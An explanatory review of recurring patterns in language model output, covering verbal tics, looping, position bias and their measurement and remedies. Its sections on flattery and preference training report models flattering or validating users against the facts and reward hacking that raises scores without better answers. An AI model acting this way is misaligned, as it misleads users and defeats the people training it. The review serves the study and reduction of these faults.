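# Recurring Patterns in Language Model Outputs: How They Are Detected and Prevented

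## What recurring output patterns are and how training creates them

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Regular users soon notice patterns in the output, such as the same adjectives in unrelated essays, answers that open by praising the question, and a page of headings in reply to a one-line query. Researchers have studied these patterns under several names, including bias, sycophancy, slop and verbal tics, mostly in separate literatures.

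A recurring pattern, or pattern bias, is a form or choice that a model produces more often than the task or a suitable comparison warrants. Counting alone cannot establish one, because appropriate repetition depends on context. A pump manual has to repeat the word "valve", and reassurance may suit a reply to someone who is bereaved but sound odd in a reply about tax codes. The review *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, current version October 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or discourse pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". It applies the label only when the pattern has been observed repeatedly across comparable contexts or recurs within one long conversation.

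Models can use a construction much more often than people do and still need it in many of those cases, as Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) show in *Not X, but When*. They studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), whose English counterpart many readers take for a mark of chatbot prose. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human texts. The researchers then examined 307 of the models' uses in context, asking whether anything had made X a live possibility and whether rejecting X added information. "The bottleneck is not the processor but the disk" passes both tests if a user has just reported that a faster processor did not help, but fails if nobody has mentioned the processor. By these tests, 45.9% of the models' uses made a needed correction, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and four (1.3%) were defective. A third of the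 33 human uses they classified were also unneeded. A filter that deleted the construction everywhere would remove nearly as many useful sentences as unneeded ones.

For patterns that lie in a choice of answer, Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, offers a more formal definition. Write P(o | a) for the probability of output o given input a, and P(o) for its probability when the input is ignored. Bias is then

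B = 1 / D( P(o | a) ‖ P(o) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the input makes no difference, the two distributions coincide, D is zero and the bias is infinite. Resnik adds that a prior leaning need not do harm, since anything that learns needs some prior expectations. Harm comes in when the answer rests on information that ought not to count, such as a person's sex.

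### The main kinds

- Loops. A model repeats a passage or an action without making progress. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model sometimes issued the same tool call (a request to run an outside program) more than once in a single response. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi replaced the service three days after launch.
- Answers swayed by position or stereotype. A model asked to judge two essays may favour whichever comes first. Evaluators look for this with a swap test: they change one detail that should not matter and check whether the answer or score changes. A stereotype works the same way when a model refers to an unnamed nurse as "she".
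- Padding and formatting. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two answers to one question from the same family of models. Before preference training (explained below) the answer was four paragraphs of prose. Afterwards it had numbered lists, bold headings and separate sections on applications and challenges, with much the same information.
- Flattery. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o responded to a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet by calling this "incredibly powerful".
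- Stock words and names. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama model continue scientific abstracts. The base version used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, the version tuned for chat 51.4 times. A model that gives heroine after heroine the same first name has a habit of the same kind.
- Sentence templates. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, looked for repeated sequences of parts of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share almost no words and have identical grammar.
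- Near-identical answers across samples. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. Among the 50 most similar answers to a request, an average of about eight different models were represented.

Flattery can be a tic, sycophancy, or both. Whether it is a tic depends on how often it recurs and how well it fits the context. Sycophancy is unwarranted agreement or praise. Wu and colleagues identify it by unsupported agreement, disproportionate praise, unjustified moral approval, and answers that reverse under pressure when the user has offered no new evidence. A single sentence can be sycophantic. A model that opens every reply with "Great question!" may still correct the user's mistake, so its reply can be honest despite the tic. Counting phrases measures the tic, but measuring sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what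 the facts supported.

Cheng and colleagues (2026), in a study reviewed by Wu and colleagues, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. In the study's experiments, people who received validating advice became less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they rated the validating assistants higher. Training methods that learn from such ratings could therefore reinforce validating advice despite its effect on users.

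### The over-representation ratio

A matched baseline is human text, or another reference, of the same genre and purpose as the model's text. The over-representation ratio compares the two:

ratio = frequency of the pattern in model text ÷ frequency in the matched baseline

In an invented example, a model writes 500,000 words of medical trial summaries, in which "significant" occurs 600 times and "journey" 30 times, or 1,200 and 60 times per million words. An evaluator then compares these rates with those in two collections of human writing. A ratio of 1 means that a word is equally frequent in the model's summaries and the human writing.

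| Word (invented rates per million) | Model's trial summaries | Human trial summaries | Newspaper articles | Ratio with matched baseline | Ratio with newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| significant | 1,200 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.2 | 12 |
| journey | 60 | 5 | 80 | 12 | 0.75 |

If the evaluator used newspapers as the baseline, they would report heavy overuse of a statistical term that trial summaries need. They would miss the real habit, which is writing about patients' "journeys".

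Genre has the same effect in real data. Shaib and colleagues found six-word templates in 95% of model-written summaries of film reviews and 38% of human-written ones, a ratio of 2.5. For systematic reviews of medical evidence, which are formulaic whoever writes them, the figures were 88.3% and 83.3%, a ratio of 1.06. Even a careful baseline depends on which human texts are included and how they are combined. In the Mandarin study, averaging four types of human writing gave 0.942 uses per 10,000 characters, while pooling all eight types gave 0.664. The highest model rate, 8.68, is 9.2 times the first figure and 13 times the second.

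Large increases in rare words can be misleading. The roughly 85-fold rise in "nuanced" starts from a rate of 0.6 per million, which is only one or two occurrences in a corpus of 2.3 million words. Juzek and Ward also doubt that training promoted "radar", which appears in the same ranking. However, they checked their list against the human-written second halves of the abstracts. Of the 814 words that the chat version used significantly more than the base version, 813 also exceeded the human rate.

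The disagreement about near-identical answers is also largely about which baseline to use. *Artificial Hivemind* compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to one prompt resemble each other partly because they answer the same prompt. They still find some excess similarity with a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the larger claim holds.

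### Habit, authorship and correctness

Public discussion often confuses three different questions: whether a model has a habit, whether a model wrote a particular text, and whether an answer is correct. A habit is a property of many outputs, and a ratio can establish it. Authorship concerns a single text, and even a strong habit is poor evidence of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a phrase occurs in 9% of model texts and 1% of human texts, and that 100 texts in a pile of 1,000 come from a model. Nine of the 100 model texts and nine of the 900 human texts contain the phrase. Someone who attributed every text with the phrase to a model would be wrong half the time and would miss 91 of the model texts. Peng and colleagues warn against using their measurements in this way.

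Trained classifiers do better, at least when there are few candidate models. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, sampled up to a million texts from each of six models and trained a classifier to identify the source. It was right 85% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies reached 49.2%, partly from traces such as heading symbols and bullet characters, which few readers would call verbal tics.

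An output can follow a recurring pattern and still be correct. Almost all the superfluous contrasts in the Mandarin study, for example, were true. Position effects are more serious, because if swapping two options changes a model's verdict on which is better, at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

### From scores to text

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Token i receives exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens, where z is a logit and T is a setting called temperature. A decoding procedure then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and top-p sampling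 restricts the draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so repeating a phrase can make another repetition more likely.

Decoding can turn a model's most likely output into its only output. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three names for a character, sampling at a temperature of 1 produces the first name in 60% of stories. At a temperature of 0.5 the share rises to 78%, and greedy decoding produces that name every time. More random sampling does not remove every pattern. Shaib and colleagues tested the model OLMo-7B with eight sampling settings, and the share of its film summaries that contained a template ranged from 95.8% to 97.8%.

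### What each training stage can add

Training proceeds in stages, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as moving from broad capabilities to particular behaviour. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the actual next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which is generally not yet suited to practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In an example from Lambert, a Llama base model asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 supplied George W. Bush, then drifted through state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar.

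Models learn whatever regularities their pretraining text contains. Resnik argues that next-token prediction cannot distinguish what is true by definition, such as nurses working in healthcare, from a social pattern, such as "nurse" often appearing with "she", because both appear only as words that occur together. Models also learn grammatical templates during pretraining. Shaib and colleagues found about three quarters of OLMo's templates in a sample of its pretraining data, compared with about a third of randomly chosen sequences, and the model had learned them by its first saved checkpoint. The random seed also has some effect. When Suzuki and colleagues trained three models on identical data with different seeds, a classifier could identify which model had produced a text 46% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing.

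Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token training on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. The model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it. It also learns the style of the examples, so if most of them share an opening or a layout, the model learns to use it too. Peng and colleagues compared checkpoints from five families of open models and found that the Mandarin contrast became more frequent after instruction tuning in all five.

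Preference training moves the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. In the classic version, raters compare pairs of answers and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting point. Lambert derives that, in the ideal result, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

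Under the formula, a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of abstracts matched for length and content, one of which contained more of the words that the chat version of Llama overuses. Raters chose that one 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.096 under the reward model's formula. Ideal training would multiply the odds of the favoured abstract by 2.6 with β at 0.1, and by 6.8 with β at 0.05. This is only a rough illustration, since the abstracts differed in many words at once and real training may not reach the ideal, but it suggests how a model could come to overuse a word like "nuanced" without anyone asking for it.

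A reward model stands in for human judgment, and researchers have catalogued its errors in judging length, formatting and flattery. Reward hacking means raising the reward score without improving the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that under heavy optimization, the score can keep rising while people's actual preference levels off or falls. Lambert lists stock openings such as "Certainly!", hedging and over-apologizing as common signs of this in early chat models. Some newer training replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, but this kind of check doesn't score the wording.

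Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Writing p for the model in training and p₀ for a frozen copy of its starting point, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log[ p(better) / p₀(better) ] − β log[ p(worse) / p₀(worse) ] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the better answer relative to the worse one. Any feature that is more common in the better answers can gain from this, whether or not it made them better. In two public sets of DPO training data, Peng and colleagues found the Mandarin contrast in preferred answers 14.7% and 26.5% more often than in rejected ones, and its density rose again in both model families with DPO checkpoints. These comparisons are observational, so they do not prove that DPO caused the rise. Nor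 does a rise amount to overuse: ten of the twelve open checkpoints stayed well below the human rate.

The importance of each training stage seems to depend on the pattern. Templates come largely from pretraining, whereas punctuation may depend more on later stages. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 still produced 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words when told to avoid them, while Llama produced none. If pretraining text alone determined these rates, models trained on similar corpora should have similar rates. But developers differ in many other ways, including their fine-tuning data and default instructions, so we can't attribute the difference to preference training from this comparison.

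Retraining can also reduce a recurring pattern without altering the whole model. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of added weights. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and the model computes with W + sBA, where B and A are two thin matrices learned in training and s is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Lowering s weakens the change in behaviour, and setting it to zero restores the original model.

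## Looping text and its remedies, from 2019

Looping was among the first faults that researchers studied in large language models. In 2019 Ari Holtzman and colleagues published *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which gave the problem its usual name. They found that a model wrote tolerable prose under random sampling but bland, repetitive text when the decoding procedure always chose the most likely continuation. They attributed this to the decoding procedure, which keeps picking high-probability words, whereas the probability of successive words in human prose varies widely.

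Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) show a typical case in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They prompted a model with the start of an encyclopedia passage about a lunar crater and decoded greedily. The model's second sentence was "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", and every later sentence repeated it.

### Why a loop keeps going

To find out how such a loop sustains itself, Xu and colleagues trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, in which only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one directly before. They then took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, pasted copies of each sentence or string one after another, and recorded the probability the model gave to each token in each copy.

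A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised it again until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It occurred even with the random strings, but the probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were likely from the start. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so it tends to start loops and then cannot escape them.

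### Remedies that change the choice of token

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling. Suppose five candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and p is 0.9. The first three add up to 0.95, so the method draws at random from those three. This makes a first repeat less likely but helps much less once a loop is under way. If self-reinforcement has raised the probability of the loop's next token to 0.97, that token alone exceeds the threshold, so top-p sampling always chooses it, as greedy decoding would.

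People prefer sampled text to greedily decoded text. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, had models continue 300 passages of news, fiction and encyclopedia text, and asked raters to compare each continuation with the original. With greedy decoding, raters judged the longer continuations by Llama 3.1 8B at least as good as the original 25.6% of the time. This rose to 38.5% with top-p sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 50 candidate tokens. The share of distinct tokens near the end of the text also rose, from 34.5% to 57.0%, compared with 73.8% in the originals.

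A second remedy from 2019, the repetition penalty, acts on the logits. Nitish Keskar and colleagues introduced it with their CTRL model. For every token that has already appeared, the decoder replaces the logit z with

z / θ

before applying the softmax, where θ is a number above 1. They suggested about 1.2. Dividing a negative logit would make the token more likely, so common implementations multiply negative logits by θ instead.

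In an invented example, a model is writing a program that already uses a variable called "count". The correct next token is "count" again, and neither alternative has appeared yet.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logit with θ = 1.2 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count | 6.0 | 66.7% | 5.0 | 42.4% |
| total | 5.2 | 30.0% | 5.2 | 51.8% |
| value | 3.0 | 3.3% | 3.0 | 5.7% |

Greedy decoding now picks "total", a variable that does not exist, so the program fails. The penalty can also damage algebraic derivations, which have to carry the same symbols from line to line, and quotations, which have to reproduce their source. Xu and colleagues make the same point about ordinary prose, since a long article must repeat the names of people and cities.

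The penalty can also be too weak to break an established loop, because it does not grow with the number of repeats. If the looping token has a logit of 15 and the next-highest token has 8, dividing 15 by 1.2 only lowers it to 12.5, and the loop continues. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes the penalty as a "band-aid solution" that can degrade performance.

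The DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") sampler, which the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed in 2024, penalizes repeated sequences and leaves single repeated tokens alone. At each step it checks whether the most recent tokens match an earlier stretch of the text. If a candidate token would extend a match that is already n tokens long, the sampler subtracts

m × b^(n − a)

from that token's logit. Here a is the match length at which the penalty starts, m sets its size and b its rate of growth. With common settings of a = 2, m = 0.8 and b = 1.75, the deduction is 0.8 after two matching tokens, 4.3 after five and 70 after ten. In the example of the established loop, the looping token would drop below its rival after six. Matching stops at certain characters, such as line breaks and quotation marks, so that the sampler does not punish the fixed layout of a dialogue.

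A program can therefore reuse a variable name under DRY without much trouble. Long exact repeats remain a problem, even when they are useful. A deduction of 70 makes it practically impossible for the model to copy an eleventh token of a contract clause or a block of standard code, unless one of the special characters has interrupted the match.

### Remedies that change the model

Unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to remove the tendency from the model itself. To the usual next-token loss, Welleck and colleagues added a cost for giving probability to tokens that have already appeared and are wrong at this point. The loss at one step is

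−log p(correct) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

where the sum runs over those earlier tokens c, and α sets the weight of the added cost. An earlier token with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.92 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11. The formula spares a repeat when the training text itself repeats the token at that point. At every other step it pushes down all the earlier tokens, which Xu and colleagues consider too blunt.

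Their own method, DITTO, targets only repeated sentences. They filled training examples with copies of one sentence and trained the model to give each copy half the probability of the one before. They mixed this training equally with normal training, so that it still included useful repetition. They report fewer loops and text closer to human writing, with no loss in the model's ability to predict real text.

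By 2023 the field had several explanations for looping, each with a remedy that worked to some degree. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) proposed a common cause, repetition in the training data. They measured it as the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate an earlier one. A 100-word passage contains 99 such pairs, so if 90 are distinct, the repetition rate is 9.1%. They sorted the text in each of five datasets by this rate, split it into six equal parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. In every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their output had more than ten times the repetition rate of their training data.

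Repetitive texts may differ from other texts in further ways, so comparing the sorted datasets cannot show whether the repetition itself causes looping. Li and colleagues therefore also trained models on the complete datasets while hiding some of the repetition. These models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens. The researchers' method, "repetition dropout", randomly blocked attention to repeated sequences 60% of the time. As a control, they blocked attention to random words at the same rate. The table gives their results for Wikipedia text with greedy decoding. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

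| Training method | Repeated word pairs | Suppression rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.1% | – | 22.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | 36.8% | 22% | 21.9 |
| Random dropout (control) | 38.3% | 19% | 23.5 |
| Gradient scaling | 12.5% | 73% | 24.7 |
| Repetition dropout | 9.8% | 79% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | – | – |

Repetition dropout reduced repetition the most, but it also made the model's predictions clearly worse, probably because some repetition in human writing helps predict what comes next. Gradient scaling, an earlier method by Xiang Lin and colleagues that weakens the training signal for tokens that have already appeared, achieved most of that reduction with less than half the increase in perplexity. Unlikelihood training did not increase perplexity, but it reduced repetition little more than the control did.

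The same account helps explain why early chatbots looped less than the base models they were built on. Without further training, Llama 2 7B repeated 47.8% of its word pairs. After Li and colleagues tuned it on Alpaca, a set of instructions with little repetition, the figure fell to 15.1%. Tuning it instead on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which had nearly twice as much repetition as Alpaca, raised the figure to 54.1%. Instruction tuning therefore reduced looping only when the examples themselves contained little repetition.

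Training data is unlikely to be the whole cause, though. Carlsson and colleagues reduced looping without penalizing repetition. In their method, hyperfitting, they trained models on just 2,000 short passages of fiction, 20 times over, until the models predicted those passages almost perfectly. With greedy decoding, 62.6% of the tokens near the end of the hyperfitted Llama 3.1 8B's texts were distinct, and raters found 42.9% of the texts at least as good as the original. Both figures were higher than those for the unmodified model with top-p sampling. Fewer than 2% of the hyperfitted models' texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training passages.

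Hyperfitting also makes it hard to accept the 2019 explanation that greedy decoding alone causes looping. A hyperfitted model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step, yet always choosing that token still produces varied text. But hyperfitting makes the model much worse at predicting real text, with perplexity on the opening passages rising from 36 to 389. Carlsson and colleagues tested prose, and a model that predicts real text so poorly may have lost accuracy on other tasks.

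### Reasoning models

Looping became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning contains many steps that resemble loops, such as restating a fact, returning to an earlier point or rechecking a result, and these steps are often appropriate.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured looping on questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled (trained on a larger model's output) looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. Most models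 looped more on harder questions. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped in 51% of its responses to hard questions and 13% of its responses to easy ones.

OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on the output of a larger model, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, it looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. If it had learned QwQ-32B's behaviour accurately, it would have looped about as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that loops come largely from errors in learning.

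Pipis and colleagues describe two ways that looping can arise. In the first, the correct next step is hard to identify, while a step backwards is easy to identify. Suppose the training examples take the correct step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. If the model cannot tell which of five possible steps is correct, the best it can do is split the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Going back is then the most likely action at 30%, so greedy decoding selects it every time. They produced this failure in small models that had to find a path through a branching network with five routes.

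The second kind of loop can occur without a difficult step. When several continuations are equally good, training leaves the model with a slight, accidental bias towards some of them. This bias recurs at similar decisions, so greedy decoding makes the same choice each time. On one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again.

Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, which is why developers commonly recommend it. But the student models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, so Pipis and colleagues call a higher temperature a stopgap. It helps a model leave a loop but doesn't make the correct step more likely.

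According to Liquid AI's summary, *Circular Reasoning* (Zenghao Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that models became stuck on an idea before they repeated any wording. Software that checks for repeated text would therefore detect such a loop late.

### Antidoom

Liquid AI, a company that develops small language models, tried to repair loops at the token where they start. Its method, Antidoom, begins by running a model at low temperature on prompts that tend to cause loops. A program marks a loop when a passage repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters, then finds the first token of the first repeat. In an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model, the most common of these tokens were "the" (11.4%), "So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%) and "Wait" (2.6%).

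At the position where the loop starts, the program collects up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's most probable tokens. Each training example consists of the text before that position, the token that started the loop and the alternatives. Antidoom trains a LoRA adapter on these examples with Final Token Preference Optimization, a method related to DPO that adjusts the model's preferences only for the last token of an unfinished passage. Liquid AI limits how often the tokens that most often start loops appear in the training set, because suppressing "Wait" or "So" everywhere would harm reasoning that depends on them.

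In the LFM model, the share of responses with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. In Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another developer, it fell from 22.9% to 1% with greedy decoding. Liquid AI reports that all benchmark scores improved for the LFM model and that scores rose markedly for Qwen. The company tested its own method. Its loop rates are not comparable with those of Pipis and colleagues, who required 20 repeats to count a response as looping.

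Liquid AI attributes the higher scores entirely to the reduction in looping, since the training examples contain no new mathematics or code. The results at different temperatures support this. Before the training, the LFM model scored better as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. Afterwards, it scored best with nearly greedy decoding and got worse as the temperature approached 1. Some of the benefit that developers had credited to random exploration may have come from avoiding loops.

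Antidoom can only redirect a model to tokens that the model already rates as plausible. If scores still rise, the model could have reached the answer in many of the loops, but decoding selected other tokens. This adds to the explanation based on errors in learning. Changing the word at the start of a loop is less likely to help when a small model assigns very little probability to the necessary step.

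The adjustment is also easy to overdo. Liquid AI stops training when the alternatives outrank the rejected token in about 35% of examples, because longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops. Even a successful round can expose other tokens that trigger loops, so the company sometimes repeats the procedure.

### Repeated tool calls

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with outside tools, can repeat actions as well as text. Xiaomi reported duplicate tool calls within single responses of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, so the problem is not confined to small models. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that the model had the highest score of any open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its release in September 2026.

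Repeating a tool call within one response is a narrower fault than repeating it over a whole task. An agent waiting for a program to finish may have good reason to check its status every minute. Within a single response, however, the model typically issues the second call before seeing the result of the first, so it has no new information to justify the repeat. A duplicate search wastes a little time, but a duplicate payment or email does real harm.

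Ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen this habit. Developers score the finished task and spread the credit evenly over everything the model wrote, so a pointless second call in a successful attempt gains as much credit as the calls that completed the task. Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes a system for correcting this, in which handwritten rules or another model acting as judge flag faulty parts of an attempt. The report lists repetition among the faults the rules can catch.

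Flagged tokens in a successful attempt receive no credit, and their share is divided equally among the rest. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are flagged and every token would otherwise have received 0.5 credit, the other 950 receive about 0.526 each. In a failed attempt, the flagged tokens take a larger share of the blame. A separate penalty on unusually long successful attempts gives the model some reason to avoid unnecessary calls.

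The report gives malformed markup, invalid tool names and malformed arguments as examples of the tool-call errors these penalties address. A duplicate call can have none of these errors. To catch duplicates, a rule would have to compare each call and its arguments with the others in the same response, since two searches with different queries may both be necessary.

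## Answers that change with irrelevant details, from 2021

A bias towards option A is harder to spot than a loop, which a reader can see in a single response. The answer "A" looks the same whether the model chose it for its content or for its letter. Evaluators need at least two responses to tell the difference, so in the swap test they ask the same question again with one irrelevant detail changed.

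When a model samples its answers, some will change even if the question stays the same, which complicates the comparison. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 6% of answers change when an evaluator repeats the questions, and 20% change when the evaluator also reverses the options. The reversal then accounts for roughly 14 percentage points. If the changed answers favour the first option as often as the last, the model is unstable but doesn't lean toward either position. The swap must also leave the correct answer the same. Exchanging "man" and "woman" in a question about who is more likely to be colour-blind, for example, changes the correct answer.

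### Labels and examples in the prompt

Early users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, often gave it a few solved examples before the real question, a technique called few-shot prompting. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the order of those examples mattered. With two film reviews as examples, one labelled positive and one negative, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 classified 88.5% of new reviews correctly. When the researchers reversed the two examples, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

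Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to GPT-3's bias towards certain labels. The model was biased towards labels that were frequent among the examples, and even more towards those near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and one final negative one, it classified nearly 90% of the reviews as negative, although half were positive. It was also biased towards words that were common in its pretraining text, and in a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

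Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the leaning by replacing the review with "N/A" and recording the probability of each label. Since "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, each label should have received 50%, but with one prompt "positive" received 61.8%. The method then divides each label's probability on a real review by its probability on "N/A" and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a review scores 58% positive and 42% negative with that prompt, dividing gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the corrected answer is negative, at 54%.

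Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and needed only a few extra runs per prompt. Occasionally it lowered accuracy slightly. When a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 extracted departure dates after seeing one example, for instance, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 95.5%. The gain also depended on the choice of empty input. On film reviews, "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while "the man." raised it to 79.4%.

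Later methods tried to estimate the leaning more accurately. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), one method replaced "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. Both kinds of empty input could give a wrong estimate in tasks that involve several sentences, so other researchers estimated the leaning from batches of real inputs.

### The letters of answer options

Multiple-choice questions are the standard format for testing language models, so a bias towards one letter can distort published scores. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on four-option exam questions. Llama 30B answered 53.1% correctly with the options in their original order. Its score rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D. The bias varied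 between models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the correct answer was C.

A model that favours A might be responding to the letter itself or to the first position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer, computed the share a model got right in each group, and measured unevenness by the standard deviation of those shares. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, left it at 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the answer reduced it to 1.0, so the letters were mainly responsible. Other models, including Llama 30B, still clearly favoured certain positions after the letters were removed.

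Removing the letters is not a reliable remedy, though. It lowered accuracy on the exam questions by 2.1 points on average, but raised it by 1.2 points when the prompt included five solved examples. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were shuffled and that it should consider them without bias didn't help either, as its unevenness rose slightly, to 6.1.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a method called PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each letter and divides it out. In an invented example, a model must choose between two texts, X and Y, and Y is correct. On content alone it would give Y twice the probability of X. It also has a prior preference that makes the letter A three times as likely as B. If the two factors multiply, as the method assumes, the results are:

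| Order of the options | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| X as A, Y as B | 60% | 40% |
| Y as A, X as B | 85.7% | 14.3% |

The model answers A both times, so it fails the swap test and gets the first version wrong. One remedy is to average each text's probability over both orders. X gets (60 + 14.3) / 2 = 37.1% and Y gets (40 + 85.7) / 2 = 62.9%, so the average favors Y, the correct answer.

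PriDe uses the same two runs to find the preference itself. For each letter, it takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities (the square root of their product), which is 71.7% for A and 23.9% for B. The effect of the content cancels out because each text appeared once under each letter. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the means become 75% and 25%, the original three-to-one preference. Dividing the first row by these preferences gives 60/75 = 0.8 for X and 40/25 = 1.6 for Y, or 33.3% and 66.7% after rescaling.

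Later questions take fewer runs, because the model has to answer each one in only one order. If it gives A 70% and B 30%, dividing by the same preference gives 0.93 and 1.2, so the answer changes to B. If it gives A 80%, the answer remains A.

Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, but Zheng and colleagues usually averaged over four rotations, in which each text appears once under each letter. For PriDe, they ran the four rotations on a sample of the questions, estimated the preference, and ran each remaining question once. With a 5% sample, this averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 runs per question. The table shows average changes across the 20 models on a set of school science questions.

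| Method | Runs per question | Change in unevenness (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the letters | 1 | −5.1 | −2.9 |
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| PriDe, 40% sample | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| Averaging over four rotations | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 |

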